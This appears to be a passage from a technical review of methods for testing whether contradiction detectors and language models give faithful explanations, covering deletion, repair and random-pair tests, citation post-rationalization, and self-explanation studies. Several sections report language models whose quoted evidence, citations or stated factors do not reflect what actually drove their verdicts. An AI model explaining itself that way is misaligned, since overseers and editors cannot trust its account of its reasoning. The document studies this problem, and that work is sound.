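The WikiContradiction dataset can support a repair test because it pairs each tagged article with a later, untagged version. The test set has about 221 of these article pairs. The simplest test is to count how often PCNN gives the tagged version a higher probability than the later one. Hsu and colleagues report accuracy over all the articles, which doesn't measure this. Chance would give 50%, and with 221 pairs, anything above about 57% would be hard to attribute to luck.

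A high count would show that the model responds to something that changed between the versions. That change might not be the contradiction, because the article may also have gained sections or lost words such as "disputed".

Two mixed versions would separate these influences. The first is the old article with only the displayed pair updated to its later wording, and the second is the later article with only that pair restored to its old wording. If the displayed contradiction produced the label, the classifier should give the first a low probability and the second a high one. If the probability depends on the rest of the text instead, the pair was not the reason for the label. This test works only for articles where the editor changed the displayed pair. The share of such articles would also be informative, because an editor who repaired something else probably found the contradiction elsewhere.

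### Restoring an original document

The ContraDoc documents of Li and colleagues avoid the problem of unrelated edits, because undoing the one artificial change removes the contradiction and nothing else. For documents that the model flags, the result can be read together with the highlight:

| | The model displays the inserted contradiction | The model displays another pair |
|---|---|---|
| **Probability falls when the original is restored** | The label depended on the contradiction shown | The label depended on a contradiction that the highlight missed |
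| **Probability stays the same** | The contradiction is real, but the label did not need it | The label depended on something else |

Changing the input and watching the verdict tests whether the explanation is faithful, which agreement with human evidence does not measure. PCNN could be tested this way only on documents where the conflicting sentences are in the same paragraph.

Passing the ContraDoc test would not guarantee the same behavior on accidental contradictions. The pair scorer described in *eTracer* learned from constructed examples and missed nearly all natural contradictions. With the same training data, the model reached an accuracy of 0.75 on them when it also used the surrounding context, so the difficulty lay partly in scoring pairs in isolation, as PCNN does. It is worth running both tests, because the Wikipedia test has natural contradictions but untidy edits, while the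 ContraDoc test has tidy edits but constructed contradictions.

### Random pairs and swapped scorers

Random pairs provide a baseline for any deletion test. The evaluator deletes the displayed pair from one copy of the document and two random sentences of similar length, from the same paragraph, from another. If both deletions lower the probability by 0.05, the displayed pair has no special role. If deleting the displayed pair lowers it by 0.30 and deleting random ones lowers it by 0.05, the displayed pair probably has a special role. The test can still miss a real effect when a lower-ranked pair moves into the top K and replaces the deleted one.

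Random pairs can also test the selection as a whole. An evaluator can give the predictor ten random pairs from each article instead of the top ten. If accuracy stays near 63%, ranking by contradiction contributes little to the labels. A drop could mean only that the predictor wasn't trained on random pairs, so the evaluator should also train a new predictor on them. If the new predictor is still less accurate than the original is with the top pairs, the top pairs are more informative.

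Replacing the scorer tests whether the top pairs work well because they contradict each other. They might instead work well because they are about the same subject or contain unusual wording. An evaluator could rank the pairs by similarity, by entailment or by a contradiction scorer trained on shuffled labels. PCNN suits this test because the contradiction score only chooses the pairs and never enters the predictor, so the ranking can change while every pair vector stays the same. If similarity works as well as contradiction, readers should not take the label as a finding that the displayed sentences conflict. If contradiction works better, selecting pairs by it helps on average, but a particular label could still come from a pair that does not conflict.

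No published study seems to have run any of these tests on a top-K pair model. Hsu and colleagues compared versions of PCNN retrained with parts removed and printed six examples, but they did not delete or repair the displayed pairs, use random pairs as a control or swap the scorer. They released their data and code, and the tests require only running the model on edited articles, except where new predictors must be trained.

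## Language models that quote the contradicting sentences

In more recent work on self-contradictory documents, a language model usually reads the whole text, says whether it contradicts itself, and quotes the sentences that conflict. The output is much like PCNN's, a label and a few sentences. But PCNN's predictor receives only ten sentence pairs, while no selection step limits what the language model's answer can depend on. The model computes its answer from the whole document and whatever it learned in training, so its quotations are not faithful by construction.

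The order of the output is also a problem. A language model generates one token at a time, and each token can depend only on the text before it. Tan and colleagues prompt the model for only a "judgement" followed by a list of quotations, so the quotations cannot influence the judgement. If the quotations came first, the judgement could depend on them, but it could still depend on the rest of the document too.

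The verdict could even depend on information from outside the document. A model that learned Tyler Acord's birthplace in training might answer yes because one sentence contradicts what it learned, then select a second sentence to quote.

In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), models checked whether a cited document was still in force, using the texts and a line from the publisher's record. The researchers removed some replacements from the record, so the line truthfully stated only that no replacement was recorded. The models then caught markedly fewer outdated citations than they did from the texts alone, and they rarely mentioned the line that had affected their verdicts. A maintenance template left at the top of a Wikipedia article could likewise affect a model's verdict on contradictions without being mentioned.

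### Judging one pair at a time

A developer can restore a limit on the language model's input by giving it only two sentences. *LegalWiz* (Mantravadi, Dalmia and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this. The system writes artificial legal documents, inserts contradictions and then searches for them. The search skips sentences of fewer than ten words and pairs each remaining sentence with up to five others that have similar embeddings. An inference model trained on MNLI then labels each pair. GPT-4o judges the pairs labeled as contradictions and any pair on which the inference model's confidence was 0.7 or lower. Its prompt contains no part of the document except the two sentences.

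The final score combines the two labels, ℓ₁ from the inference model and ℓ₂ from GPT-4o, weighted by the models' confidences p₁ and p₂:

score = (p₁ℓ₁ + p₂ℓ₂)/(p₁ + p₂)

A label is 1 for a contradiction and 0 otherwise, and a score above 0.5 counts as a contradiction. So when the models disagree, the system uses the label from the more confident one. For example, if the inference model labels a pair 1 with confidence 0.75 and GPT-4o labels it 0 with confidence 0.90, the score is 0.75/1.65 = 0.45, and the system drops the pair.

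Annotators labeled 100 pairs from within single documents. The published rates imply that 38 were real contradictions and that the detectors did as follows:

| Detector | Pairs flagged | Real contradictions among them |
|---|---|---|
| Inference model alone | 83 | 31 |
| GPT-4o alone | 39 | 29 |
| Both combined | 38 | 34 |

The combination is clearly better in this test, but the test is small. Another limitation is that the 100 pairs came from the detectors' output and the list of inserted contradictions, so an accidental contradiction that every detector missed would not be counted as a miss.

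When such a system gives one pair as the reason for flagging a document, that pair is the actual reason, as with maximum pooling. One false alarm involved two sentences about summaries. According to the first, they are sent out automatically on submission, and according to the second, two people must approve them before submission. Both can be true, and a contributor shown this pair could refute the flag by pointing that out. However, GPT-4o cannot use a third sentence that reconciles the other two. It also writes its justification after the label, so the justification is no more certain to be faithful than a quotation would be.

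### A search tool for editors

CLAIRE, a system by Semnani and colleagues, leaves the final verdict to a person. To check a fact, a language model searches the encyclopedia, reads up to 15 passages and uses them to choose its next query, for at most ten steps. It can also request a comparison of people or things with similar names, or an explanation of a technical term. A browser extension then highlights suspicious claims on the page and links to the evidence.

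Eight experienced editors, with a median of about 2,100 edits, tried the extension. Each spent 30 minutes looking for inconsistencies in one article with the extension and 30 minutes on another article without it. They could not search elsewhere when using the extension, but could use any other tool when working without it, including search engines and chatbots. They found 64.7% more inconsistencies with the extension, and seven of the eight felt more confident using it.

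This is good evidence that showing editors conflicting passages is useful, since the alternative was not artificially weak. The size of the benefit is much less certain, because only eight people took part and the articles came from a pool of ten that the researchers already knew to contain several inconsistencies. Of the 44 facts that CLAIRE flagged in the random sample of 700, only 23 were inconsistent. Editors using it on ordinary articles would therefore spend more of their time on false alarms, which were among the participants' main complaints.

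The study did not test faithfulness, which an editor who can check the linked passages seldom needs.

### Deleting the quotations and asking again

In Tan and colleagues' redact-and-retry method, a program deletes the sentences that a language model has quoted and runs the model again, repeating this until the verdict is no. The first verdict is the one used for the document, and the quotations from all rounds are the evidence.

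Redact-and-retry deletes the quoted sentences to collect more evidence, but each deletion also tests whether the verdict needed them. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, had used the same idea as a deliberate test. They asked a model to list the words it needed to classify a text, masked those words and asked for the label again, with "unknown" as a possible answer. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, the lists passed this test on only two of four tasks. Madsen et al. recommend asking again in a new session, because the earlier conversation could influence the answer. Redact-and-retry follows this recommendation, since each retry contains only the instructions and the shortened document.

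If the verdict always depended on the first quotations, every document would need exactly one retry. Documents needed between 2.5 and 3 retries on average, whether or not they really contained a contradiction. The share of retries that produced another yes can be calculated from these averages, because only the last retry for each document ends in no. With an average of 2.95, 1.95 of every 2.95 retries, or 66%, produced another yes.

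| | GPT-4o | LLaMA3.2-90B |
|---|---|---|
| Retries answered yes, contradictory documents | 66% | 60% |
| Retries answered yes, consistent documents wrongly flagged | 65% | 61% |
| Consistent documents flagged on first reading | 40% | 25% |

After a deletion, GPT-4o still answered yes for 65% of wrongly flagged documents, compared with 40% of consistent documents in general. Something in the wrongly flagged documents other than the quoted sentences apparently kept producing that answer.

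Some retries may have occurred because the first quotations missed the inserted sentence, so the contradiction was still there on the next reading. They did so in about 30% of the contradictory documents that GPT-4o flagged, but this is unlikely to explain the whole average number of retries. If the other 70% had all stopped after one retry, these 30% would have needed about 7.6 each. In 17% of the flagged documents, GPT-4o never quoted the inserted sentence, and the loop ended when it answered no with that sentence still in the text. The sentence it contradicted may have been deleted by then, or GPT-4o may have failed to detect the conflict.

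The documents may also contain contradictions introduced by their original writers, since the researchers who built the collection tracked only the ones they inserted. If so, a second yes would be correct, and the first quotation would be one of several reasons for the verdict. But the retry count doesn't closely follow the number of known contradictions. GPT-4o's average retry count rose only from 2.95 to 3.61 on the joined documents, which contain two inserted contradictions each.

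Deleting a sentence may leave an effect without its cause, which could look like a new inconsistency. The program deletes any sentence worded similarly enough to a quotation, so it might remove both of two long sentences that differ only in a year, or neither if the model paraphrased them. A language model can also give different answers to the same input, which *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) raises as a more general problem with such tests. Tan and colleagues used the setting that minimizes this variation, but repeating the question without deleting anything would show how much remained.

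The averages also don't show the share of documents where the first deletion was enough, which is the most useful figure. Many documents may have needed only one retry while a few needed many more.

One variant of the method nearly tests whether the quotations are sufficient for the verdict. After the last retry, the model receives only the collected quotations and returns those it classifies as inconsistent. If it returns none, the verdict changes to no. With GPT-4o, this step overturned about 7% of the correct yes verdicts and 11% of the wrong ones. The quotations alone were therefore nearly always enough to keep the verdict, although the prompt describes them as already flagged, which makes agreement more likely. Together with the retry counts, this suggests that GPT-4o's quotations are often sufficient for its verdict but not necessary.

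### Naming the three most influential factors

*Necessary or Sufficient?* (Pawar, Ramanayake et al., 2026) tested explanations from newer models more directly. The study compared eight configurations: Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, and GPT-5.4 at four levels of reasoning effort. In one task, the model chose one of 13 financial advisors for a client described by 18 fields, such as age and financial goals. In the other, it rated the risk of a prompt from 1 to 5. Each prompt combined a harmless request with three or four risky passages of different types, such as profanity or an attempt to extract data. Each task had 100 artificial cases, and in both tasks the model had to rank the three factors that most influenced its decision.

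The researchers then altered the input and ran the model three times on each version. A factor's necessity score is the share of runs in which changing or removing it changed the decision. Its sufficiency score is the share in which the decision stayed the same when the researchers kept that factor and hid the other changeable information. They compared the model's ranking of the factors with their ranking by score, using a rank correlation that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no relation. They also checked whether any factor the model left out scored higher than the lowest-scoring one it named.

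| | Choosing an advisor | Rating a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with necessity | 0.349 | 0.431 |
| Correlation with sufficiency | 0.354 | 0.580 |
| An unnamed factor had higher necessity | 57.6% | 25.8% |
| An unnamed factor had higher sufficiency | 58.1% | 8.9% |

The explanations contain some real information, but they often omit a factor that mattered more than one they include. The rates are lower for prompts partly because a prompt with three risky passages has no fourth to omit. The rates for advisors may be somewhat too high, since the best of 15 unnamed factors, each measured with three runs, will sometimes score well by luck.

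More reasoning helped GPT-5.4 choose which factors to name. In the advisor task, the share of answers that omitted a factor with higher sufficiency fell from 76% without reasoning to 40% at the highest setting. The order of the named factors did not improve as steadily.

These percentages don't carry over to quoted sentence pairs. It is easier to change which of 13 advisors is chosen, or to move a risk score by one point, than to change a yes to a no. Each score also measures one factor alone, which doesn't work for a contradiction between two sentences. Keeping only "The Wend Bridge opened in 1931" would give a sufficiency near zero even if the verdict depended entirely on its conflict with "Construction began in 1934". An evaluator would have to keep or change the two sentences together.

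The comparison with unnamed factors still applies, and it may matter more for documents. A model that quotes one pair from a 40-sentence article leaves out 779 others. Deleting the quoted pair shows whether it affected the classification, but finding out whether it had the largest effect requires testing other pairs too.

### Citations attached after the answer

A similar problem arises in systems that retrieve passages, answer a question and cite the passages as sources. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss et al., 2024) calls a citation correct if the passage supports the statement, and faithful only if the passage also influenced the statement. In post-rationalization, the model answers from what it learned in training and then finds a passage that seems to fit.

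To test for this, they took a short phrase from an answer by Command R+, a model trained to cite sources, added it to another passage, and asked the question again. The model cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when the passage was random, 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% when the model had already cited it for something else.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, with a control in which they added nothing. Even in the control, the model cited passages it had already cited, so those passages are a poor choice for a raw count. For relevant but uncited passages, adding four words moved between 9% and 15% of citations on three sets of questions about Wikipedia, and 3% on a set based on other web pages. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in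 *The Dark Knight* and cited the article about him. After the researchers added four words of that answer to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited the cartoon instead.

Three search agents trained from the same model with rewards for correct answers did not cite more faithfully than it did, and one did slightly worse. This is unsurprising, since the reward did not depend on the citations. Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge another interpretation of the test. The altered passage contains the words of the answer, so a model that cites it could be following the instruction to use the passages.

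van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, avoid this ambiguity by examining the computation inside Llama-3.1-8B. They ran the model on the same question with a relevant and an irrelevant document, copied internal values from one run to the other, and measured how the tendency to cite changed. It depended heavily on whether the same name, such as "Uganda", appeared in both the question and the document. Amplifying the components involved by 20% restored more than 90% of missing citations with almost no effect on the accuracy of the answers. The model's decision to cite is therefore at least partly separate from its production of the answer, although the evidence comes from one small model and mostly from simple questions.

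A contradiction is harder to quote by matching words, because the two sentences have to conflict. But if a document contains a real conflict, a model that answered yes for another reason could still find it afterwards, and the quotation would be correct but unfaithful. An editor might prefer a system that searches for evidence separately. In *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026), models found the right documents reliably but had trouble locating the exact passage. Adding citations after the answer improved the identification of evidence, but the cited passages matched the claims less closely.

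### Asking the model to repair the contradiction

No published study seems to have set out to test whether a quoted contradiction was the reason for a language model's verdict. Redact-and-retry comes closest, but it works by deleting text. A language model could instead rewrite the text to remove the contradiction.

Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, tested this kind of edit on film reviews and natural language inference. Ten models, ranging from 1 billion to more than 70 billion parameters, labeled a text, made a small edit intended to change their own label, then labeled the edited version. Each doubling in model size raised the success rate by about 12 percentage points. When a model was asked to identify the key evidence before editing, its edits matched human highlights better but changed the label less often,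 so a prompt can make an explanation look more convincing while making it less faithful.

To test a quoted contradiction, the model would correct one of the two sentences and leave the rest of the document unchanged. It would then judge the corrected version in a new session. If it still finds a contradiction, the quoted one was not necessary for the verdict. If it no longer finds one, that result still needs to be compared with the verdict after an edit that preserves the conflict.

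There is some reason to expect many quotations to pass. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that other models predicted a model's behavior better when they had its explanations. For the best models, the explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. This figure is an average over many answers, so a contributor disputing one verdict would still need the test done on their own article.
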